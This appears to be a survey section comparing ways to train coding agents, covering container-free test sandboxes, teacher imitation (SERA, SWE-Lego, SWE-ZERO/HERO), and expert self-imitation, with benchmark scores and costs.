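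### SWE-MiniSandbox: real tests without containers

*SWE-MiniSandbox* reduces the overhead of containers while still using real test results, which helps if that overhead is the main problem and not the installation itself. It gives each attempt a private directory and uses Linux kernel features to hide the rest of the file system. Each project's dependencies go into a Python virtual environment, a folder of packages that shares one Python installation with other projects. A typical environment takes up about 100 MB, and the system stores it as a compressed archive until an attempt needs it.

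This cut storage from 295 GB to 13.5 GB for SWE-smith, and from 605 GB to 89 GB for SWE-bench Verified, where almost every task has its own container image. Preparing an environment took about 24 seconds instead of 89.

The researchers fine-tuned two small Qwen models on trajectories collected with each system, then trained them by reinforcement learning on 1,600 SWE-smith tasks. They also trained SWE-agent-LM-7B, an existing model. The table shows scores on SWE-bench Verified before and after reinforcement learning.

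| Model | With containers | With MiniSandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 3 billion parameters | 5.2% → 8.6% | 5.8% → 9.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 7 billion parameters | 7.8% → 12.4% | 7.0% → 11.8% |
| SWE-agent-LM-7B | 13.4% → 16.4% | 13.4% → 16.8% |

The final scores differ by at most three tasks out of 500, so dropping the containers had no visible effect on learning. However, all three models are weak and the training was short.

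MiniSandbox doesn't make more projects runnable. The researchers used only the SWE-smith tasks that worked with the default installation commands, about 20,000 of 50,000. Some of the storage saving may therefore come from leaving out projects with complicated dependencies. The system runs only on Linux, and its isolation is weaker than a container's, so it is unsuitable for code that might be malicious.

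The speed advantage also depends on the load. With 128 environments on one machine, attempts finished faster than in containers. With 256, attempts averaged 551 seconds, compared with 431 in containers, because the environments competed for the disk and processors. Spreading the 256 over two machines cut the average to 259 seconds, compared with 416 in containers.

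## Imitation compared with test rewards: SERA and mixed recipes

SWE-MiniSandbox reduces the resources needed to run tests, but a team can also train a capable agent without any tests, by having it imitate a stronger model. The best evidence for this approach comes from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). *SERA* (Shen, Tormoen and colleagues, January 2026) presented a 32-billion-parameter agent trained only by supervised fine-tuning. The team had 32 graphics processors and five members, two of them advisers.

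### Two attempts at the same change

SERA needs a repository and a stronger "teacher" model, but no issue, planted bug or test. It produces training examples in four steps:

1. A program picks a function from the repository and one of 51 general types of bug. It tells the teacher that the function has such a bug, although nobody has checked. The teacher explores the code and changes something. The result is often a cleanup or better documentation instead of a bug fix.
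2. The teacher reads its own trajectory and describes the change in the style of a pull request.
3. The teacher starts again from the original code and tries to make the same change from the description alone.
4. A program compares the two patches line by line.

The score is

r = (lines of the first patch that also appear in the second) / (lines of the first patch)

If the first patch has ten lines and the second contains six of them, r is 0.6. Shen and colleagues call the second attempt "hard-verified" if r is 1 and "soft-verified" if it is between 0 and 1.

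This score measures how closely the two attempts agree, not whether they are correct. Two attempts that share a mistake can score well, while a good second patch that is written differently gets a low score, as it would under SWE-RL's similarity reward. But SERA uses the score only to select examples, so the model being trained can't learn to exploit it.

Shen and colleagues ran this procedure on 121 of the SWE-smith projects and collected more than 200,000 trajectories. SERA removes the need for tests, but its teacher worked in containers and could run code to try out its changes. The results therefore don't show that the method works equally well on projects that nobody can install.

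### Scores and costs

The student was Qwen3-32B, which solves 24.4% of SWE-bench Verified without extra training. The table shows its scores after training on second attempts from two teachers, with a limit of 32,000 tokens per attempt.

| Teacher | Teacher's own score | Trajectories | Student's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5-Air | 50.5% | 16,000 | 46.6% |
| GLM-4.6 | 60.8% | 16,000 | 47.1% |
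| GLM-4.6 | 60.8% | about 25,000 | 49.5% |

With 64,000 tokens per attempt, the last model solved 54.2%. At 16,000 trajectories, a teacher that scored ten points higher made almost no difference, so something else must have been limiting the student, perhaps the number of examples or the 32,000-token limit in training.

The method costs much less than reinforcement learning. Generating 3,000 trajectories with GLM-4.5-Air and training a student on them cost about $560, and the student reached 39.7%. SkyRL-Agent used reinforcement learning to bring the same base model to 39.4%, which cost about $9,200 at the same price per GPU-hour, or 16 times as much. Shen and colleagues estimate the ratio at 26, based on a curve fitted to their results.

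These prices exclude the cost of training the teacher. SERA can be this cheap because another company, Z.ai, had already trained and released good agents.

Shen and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning is too demanding for small teams. It needs containers that run throughout training and a system to coordinate them with the model's updates. Its results can depend on minor settings and on chance, and a weak model produces few successes to learn from. They also note that recent papers on the method average 12 or more authors. Author counts are weak evidence, but DeepSWE's container crashes and Kuaishou's sandbox faults support the argument.

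### How much verification matters

Shen and colleagues tested whether agreement between patches matters by training models on second attempts with minimum agreement scores of 0, 0.25, 0.75 and 1. With up to 7,400 examples, the results differed by at most 2.9 points and showed no clear benefit from stricter selection. They then trained their final model on unverified attempts.

The experiment doesn't prove that verification is useless. Each result is an average of three runs, and a statistical test for a difference came fairly close to the usual threshold (p = 0.066). More importantly, even a score of 1 only means that a patch matches another patch that no test has checked, so the experiment compares degrees of agreement between patches rather than tested examples with untested ones.

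A comparison with SWE-smith comes closer, because SWE-smith's trajectories had passed tests. With the same teacher, the same base model and 4,776 trajectories from each source, SERA's data gave 30.0% and SWE-smith's gave 25.3%. But the tasks also differed, and an older Qwen model trained on SWE-smith's data did better, reaching 32.6%.

The teacher's reasoning mattered far more than verification. A student trained on 4,200 trajectories scored 41.0%. When Shen and colleagues deleted the reasoning from the training data, leaving only the commands, the score fell to 23.0%, about the same as the untrained model's. The importance of reasoning may explain why correctness mattered so little, since even a failed attempt shows how to search a repository and turn an intention into an edit. Shen and colleagues suggest that correct examples may become necessary once a model has learned these skills.

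They also found, across 1,036 evaluation runs, that agents whose patches share more lines with the reference patches solve more tasks. This compares averages for whole runs, so it doesn't show that shared lines can separate a correct patch from a wrong one on the same task, as a reward must.

### Specializing in one codebase

Because SERA needs no tests, a company could use it to train an agent on its own private code. Shen and colleagues simulated this with three of the SWE-bench test projects. For each project they used 8,000 trajectories, which cost about $1,300 in total.

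| Project | Student, 32,000 tokens | Teacher, 32,000 tokens | Student, 64,000 tokens | Teacher, 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Django | 52.2% | 51.2% | 56.6% | 58.6% |
| Sympy | 51.1% | 48.9% | 48.0% | 56.0% |
| Sphinx | 37.1% | 43.5% | 35.6% | 48.9% |

The student models matched or slightly beat their teacher on two projects, but only under the shorter context limit. They had trained on sequences of at most 32,000 tokens, and the teacher made much better use of the longer context.

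The training data contained none of the test issues, but it came from five snapshots of each project, spread over the years the test tasks cover. The later snapshots should already include the fixes for earlier issues, so some of the gain could come from having seen the corrected code.

### SWE-Lego: more from the same trajectories

In *SWE-Lego*, Tao, Chen and colleagues (2026) at Huawei also used only supervised fine-tuning, but they kept tests as a filter. They assembled 32,119 runnable tasks, 18,409 from real pull requests and the rest from planted bugs. Their teacher model, Qwen3-Coder-480B, produced about 14,100 usable successes. They also kept 4,000 failed attempts in which the teacher had found the right files but not the right fix. Adding these raised an 8-billion-parameter model's score from 41.0% to 42.2%, so failures can be somewhat useful for imitation.

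They changed ordinary fine-tuning in two ways. First, they applied error masking, as in the Nebius warm-up, to faulty commands such as a request for lines beyond the end of a file. They didn't mask errors from running tests or reproducing the bug, because these are a normal part of debugging. Second, they used a curriculum that began with short trajectories and added longer ones in two later stages.

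| Training | 8 billion parameters | 32 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 39.4% | 48.8% |
| Curriculum only | 40.2% | 50.4% |
| Error masking only | 41.8% | 51.8% |
| Both | 42.2% | 52.6% |

Masking helped more than the curriculum, which added less than a point when combined with masking. That gain could be chance, since the scores of repeated runs in SERA's experiments typically varied by about 1.2 points (one standard deviation).

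Tao and colleagues also measured how much leaked answers raise scores. The larger model solved 52.6% of SWE-bench Verified when it could not see later project history, and 57.6% when it could. The benchmark's standard container images may have exposed that history until September 2025. Older scores, including those of agents trained by reinforcement learning, could therefore be several points too high.

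### SWE-ZERO to SWE-HERO: learning from tasks that don't run

Imitation can also use the many tasks that nobody has made runnable. In the NVIDIA project *From SWE-ZERO to SWE-HERO*, Ludwig, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) pooled more than 180,000 Python tasks from existing datasets, but only about 13,500 had working containers.

In the first stage, SWE-ZERO, the teacher worked on every task in the same sandbox, without the project's dependencies. It could search, read and edit files, but was told not to run Python or tests. A program discarded the 35% of trajectories that broke this rule. After further checks, 300,000 trajectories from 150,000 tasks remained, and nobody knows which of these trajectories contain correct fixes.

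The second stage, SWE-HERO, added 13,200 trajectories in which the same teacher could run code. Ludwig and colleagues kept failed attempts here too, because they had few examples. The table shows results for the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder.

| Training | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Multilingual |
|---|---|---|
| Second stage only | 55.7% | 30.8% |
| First stage only | 57.5% | – |
| Both stages | 62.2% | 44.1% |

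The first stage added 6.5 points on Python tasks and 13.3 on tasks in other languages, although all its training tasks were in Python. The two-stage model was trained on about 24 times as many trajectories as the one that skipped the first stage, so the comparison shows that tasks without environments are useful, but not that this order of training is best. Adding more pull requests also brings diminishing returns. With a 14-billion-parameter model, going from 4,000 to 150,000 raised the score from 42.1% to 49.1%.

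When they could only read and edit code, the student nearly matched its teacher, again Qwen3-Coder-480B, solving 57.7% of SWE-bench Verified compared with the teacher's 59.4%. Running code raised the teacher's score by 10.2 points, to 69.6%, but the student's by only 4.5, to 62.2%. Perhaps 13,200 examples were too few to teach the student to make full use of test output.

### One to More, More to One: test rewards and self-imitation

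A very good model may have no suitable teacher. Zhao and colleagues at Alibaba faced this problem in *One to More, More to One* (September 2026). Their starting model, Qwen3.6-27B, already solved 81.6% of SWE-bench Pro V2, a revised version of SWE-bench Pro. They used no solutions from outside models.

When they trained this model on all kinds of tasks together, gains on one kind often came with losses on another. So they trained three copies as experts: one for services, data and security, one for user-facing applications, and one for systems and developer tools. Each expert alternated between reinforcement learning on test results and supervised fine-tuning on its own successful attempts. The fine-tuning used up to four successes from each task the expert now rarely solved, but only one from each task it always solved. Between rounds, they tested the expert again and chose new tasks of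 suitable difficulty.

The table shows each expert's score on its own kind of task, using 618 tasks from SWE-bench Pro that passed an audit.

| Stage | Services, data and security | User-facing applications | Systems and tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 51.7% | 54.4% | 51.9% |
| Reinforcement learning | 53.5% | 55.1% | 52.6% |
| Fine-tuning on own successes | 57.3% | 56.6% | 55.4% |
| More reinforcement learning | 58.7% | 58.4% | 57.0% |
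| More fine-tuning on own successes | 59.6% | 58.9% | 57.5% |

The first round of fine-tuning improved the model more than the reinforcement learning before it. Reinforcement learning had raised the average success rate on the training tasks, but the rate fell on 839 of the 2,769 tasks. Fine-tuning covered 751 of these, and 492 returned to at least their original rate. Some of that recovery is probably due to chance, because each rate came from only about four attempts, and a task whose rate dropped by chance is likely to rise again. The results don't show how much a longer first round of reinforcement learning would have helped.

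Zhao and colleagues then merged the experts into one model. This student, a fresh copy of the starting model, attempts a task, and the expert for that kind of task assigns a probability to every token the student wrote. The advantage of a token is

Aₜ = log(p_expert / p_student) + 0.25 × max(0, log(p_expert / p_start))

where p_start is the token's probability under the starting model. If the expert gives a token a probability of 0.4 and the other two give it 0.2, the advantage is about +0.87. If the expert gives it 0.1, the advantage is about −0.69. Every token gets its own signal, and the tests play no part in this stage.

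The merged model solved 58.0% of the 618 tasks, compared with 52.6% for the starting model and 55.5% for ordinary reinforcement learning on all tasks together. Using the right expert for each task would give about 58.7%, so merging kept about nine-tenths of the experts' gain over the starting model.

The team also used these 618 tasks to choose the best version of each expert at every stage, which probably inflates the scores. Results on other benchmarks are more reliable. The merged model beat the starting model by 4.6 points on SWE-bench Pro V2, reaching 86.2%, and by 3.9 points on SWE-bench Multilingual.

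### Four training signals compared

The projects in this field use four main training signals. The last row of the table gives example costs, in different units and from models of different sizes.

| | Reference patches | Teacher trajectories | The model's own successes | Test rewards with a policy gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data needed | Issues and merged patches | Repositories and a stronger model | Runnable tasks that the model sometimes solves | Runnable tasks with both successes and failures |
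| Shows the steps | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Accepts other correct solutions | No | Yes, if the teacher finds them and the filter keeps them | Yes, if the tests do | Yes, if the tests do |
| Learns from failures | No | Only by copying useful parts | No | Yes, by making their actions less likely |
| Limited by a teacher | No, but tied to the human patches | Largely | No | No |
| Example of cost | 376 A100-hours (SWE-Llama) | $560 (SERA with 3,000 trajectories) | 11 to 17 attempts per success (Nebius and SWE-Gym) | 9,180 H100-hours (DeepSWE) |

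Teacher trajectories include the steps that reference patches leave out, and the results from SERA and SWE-HERO suggest that the teacher's attempts don't all have to succeed.

A model's own successful attempts fit its abilities better than a teacher's do, but training on them helps only if the model is good enough. Pan and colleagues made a weak agent worse by training it on its own successes, while Zhao and colleagues improved a strong one, though their procedures also differed in many other respects.

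### Which comparisons are fair

Many published comparisons change the model, data and harness at once. For example, *SWE-TRACE* compares its agent's score of 63.5% with SWE-Master's 61.4%. The two agents use different base models and harnesses, so the difference is weak evidence about their training methods.

SERA and SkyRL-Agent share a base model, but SERA's student could copy a model that solves 50.5% or 60.8% of the benchmark, while SkyRL-Agent's had to discover solutions for itself. Their costs show that copying a good agent is cheaper than training one by trial and error, but not whether a model learns more from imitation or from test rewards.

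SWE-Lego and SWE-HERO use the same teacher and harness. SWE-HERO's second stage alone reached 55.7% with 13,200 trajectories, including failed ones, while SWE-Lego reached 52.6% with about 18,000, most of them successful. This again suggests that filtering by tests is not essential for imitation, although the base models differ.

Testing the same model before and after reinforcement learning gives better evidence. Reinforcement learning added 18.5 points to the Nebius agent's score after rejection fine-tuning, and 3.6 points to the larger *SWE-Master* agent's score after extensive imitation of two teachers. Test rewards can therefore improve a model beyond what imitation achieved, though the gain may be small if the imitation was thorough. These results don't show whether more teacher trajectories at the same cost would have helped as much.

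SWE-RL's comparison with supervised fine-tuning doesn't settle the question either, because its reward was similarity, not test results.

### When each approach is the better choice

Imitation is the better choice for a small team when a much stronger open model exists. It is also practical for private code with few tests and can use tasks that don't run. But its advantage depends on how much stronger the teacher is than the student. Qwen3.5-9B, for example, already does about as well as GLM-4.5-Air on SWE-bench Verified, so it would probably learn little from that teacher.

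Test rewards become more attractive as that gap closes. Shen and colleagues say that reinforcement learning may be the only way to improve the best models, which have no stronger teacher. Reinforcement learning works only if the model already solves some of the tasks, the tests are fair and the containers are reliable. A team that can't meet these conditions may get more from imitation, even with an imperfect teacher.

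A team with a good teacher and some runnable tasks could use the tasks that don't run for imitation, as Ludwig and colleagues did, and save the runnable ones for reinforcement learning. Ludwig and colleagues used their runnable tasks for more imitation, so their results don't show how much test rewards would have added.
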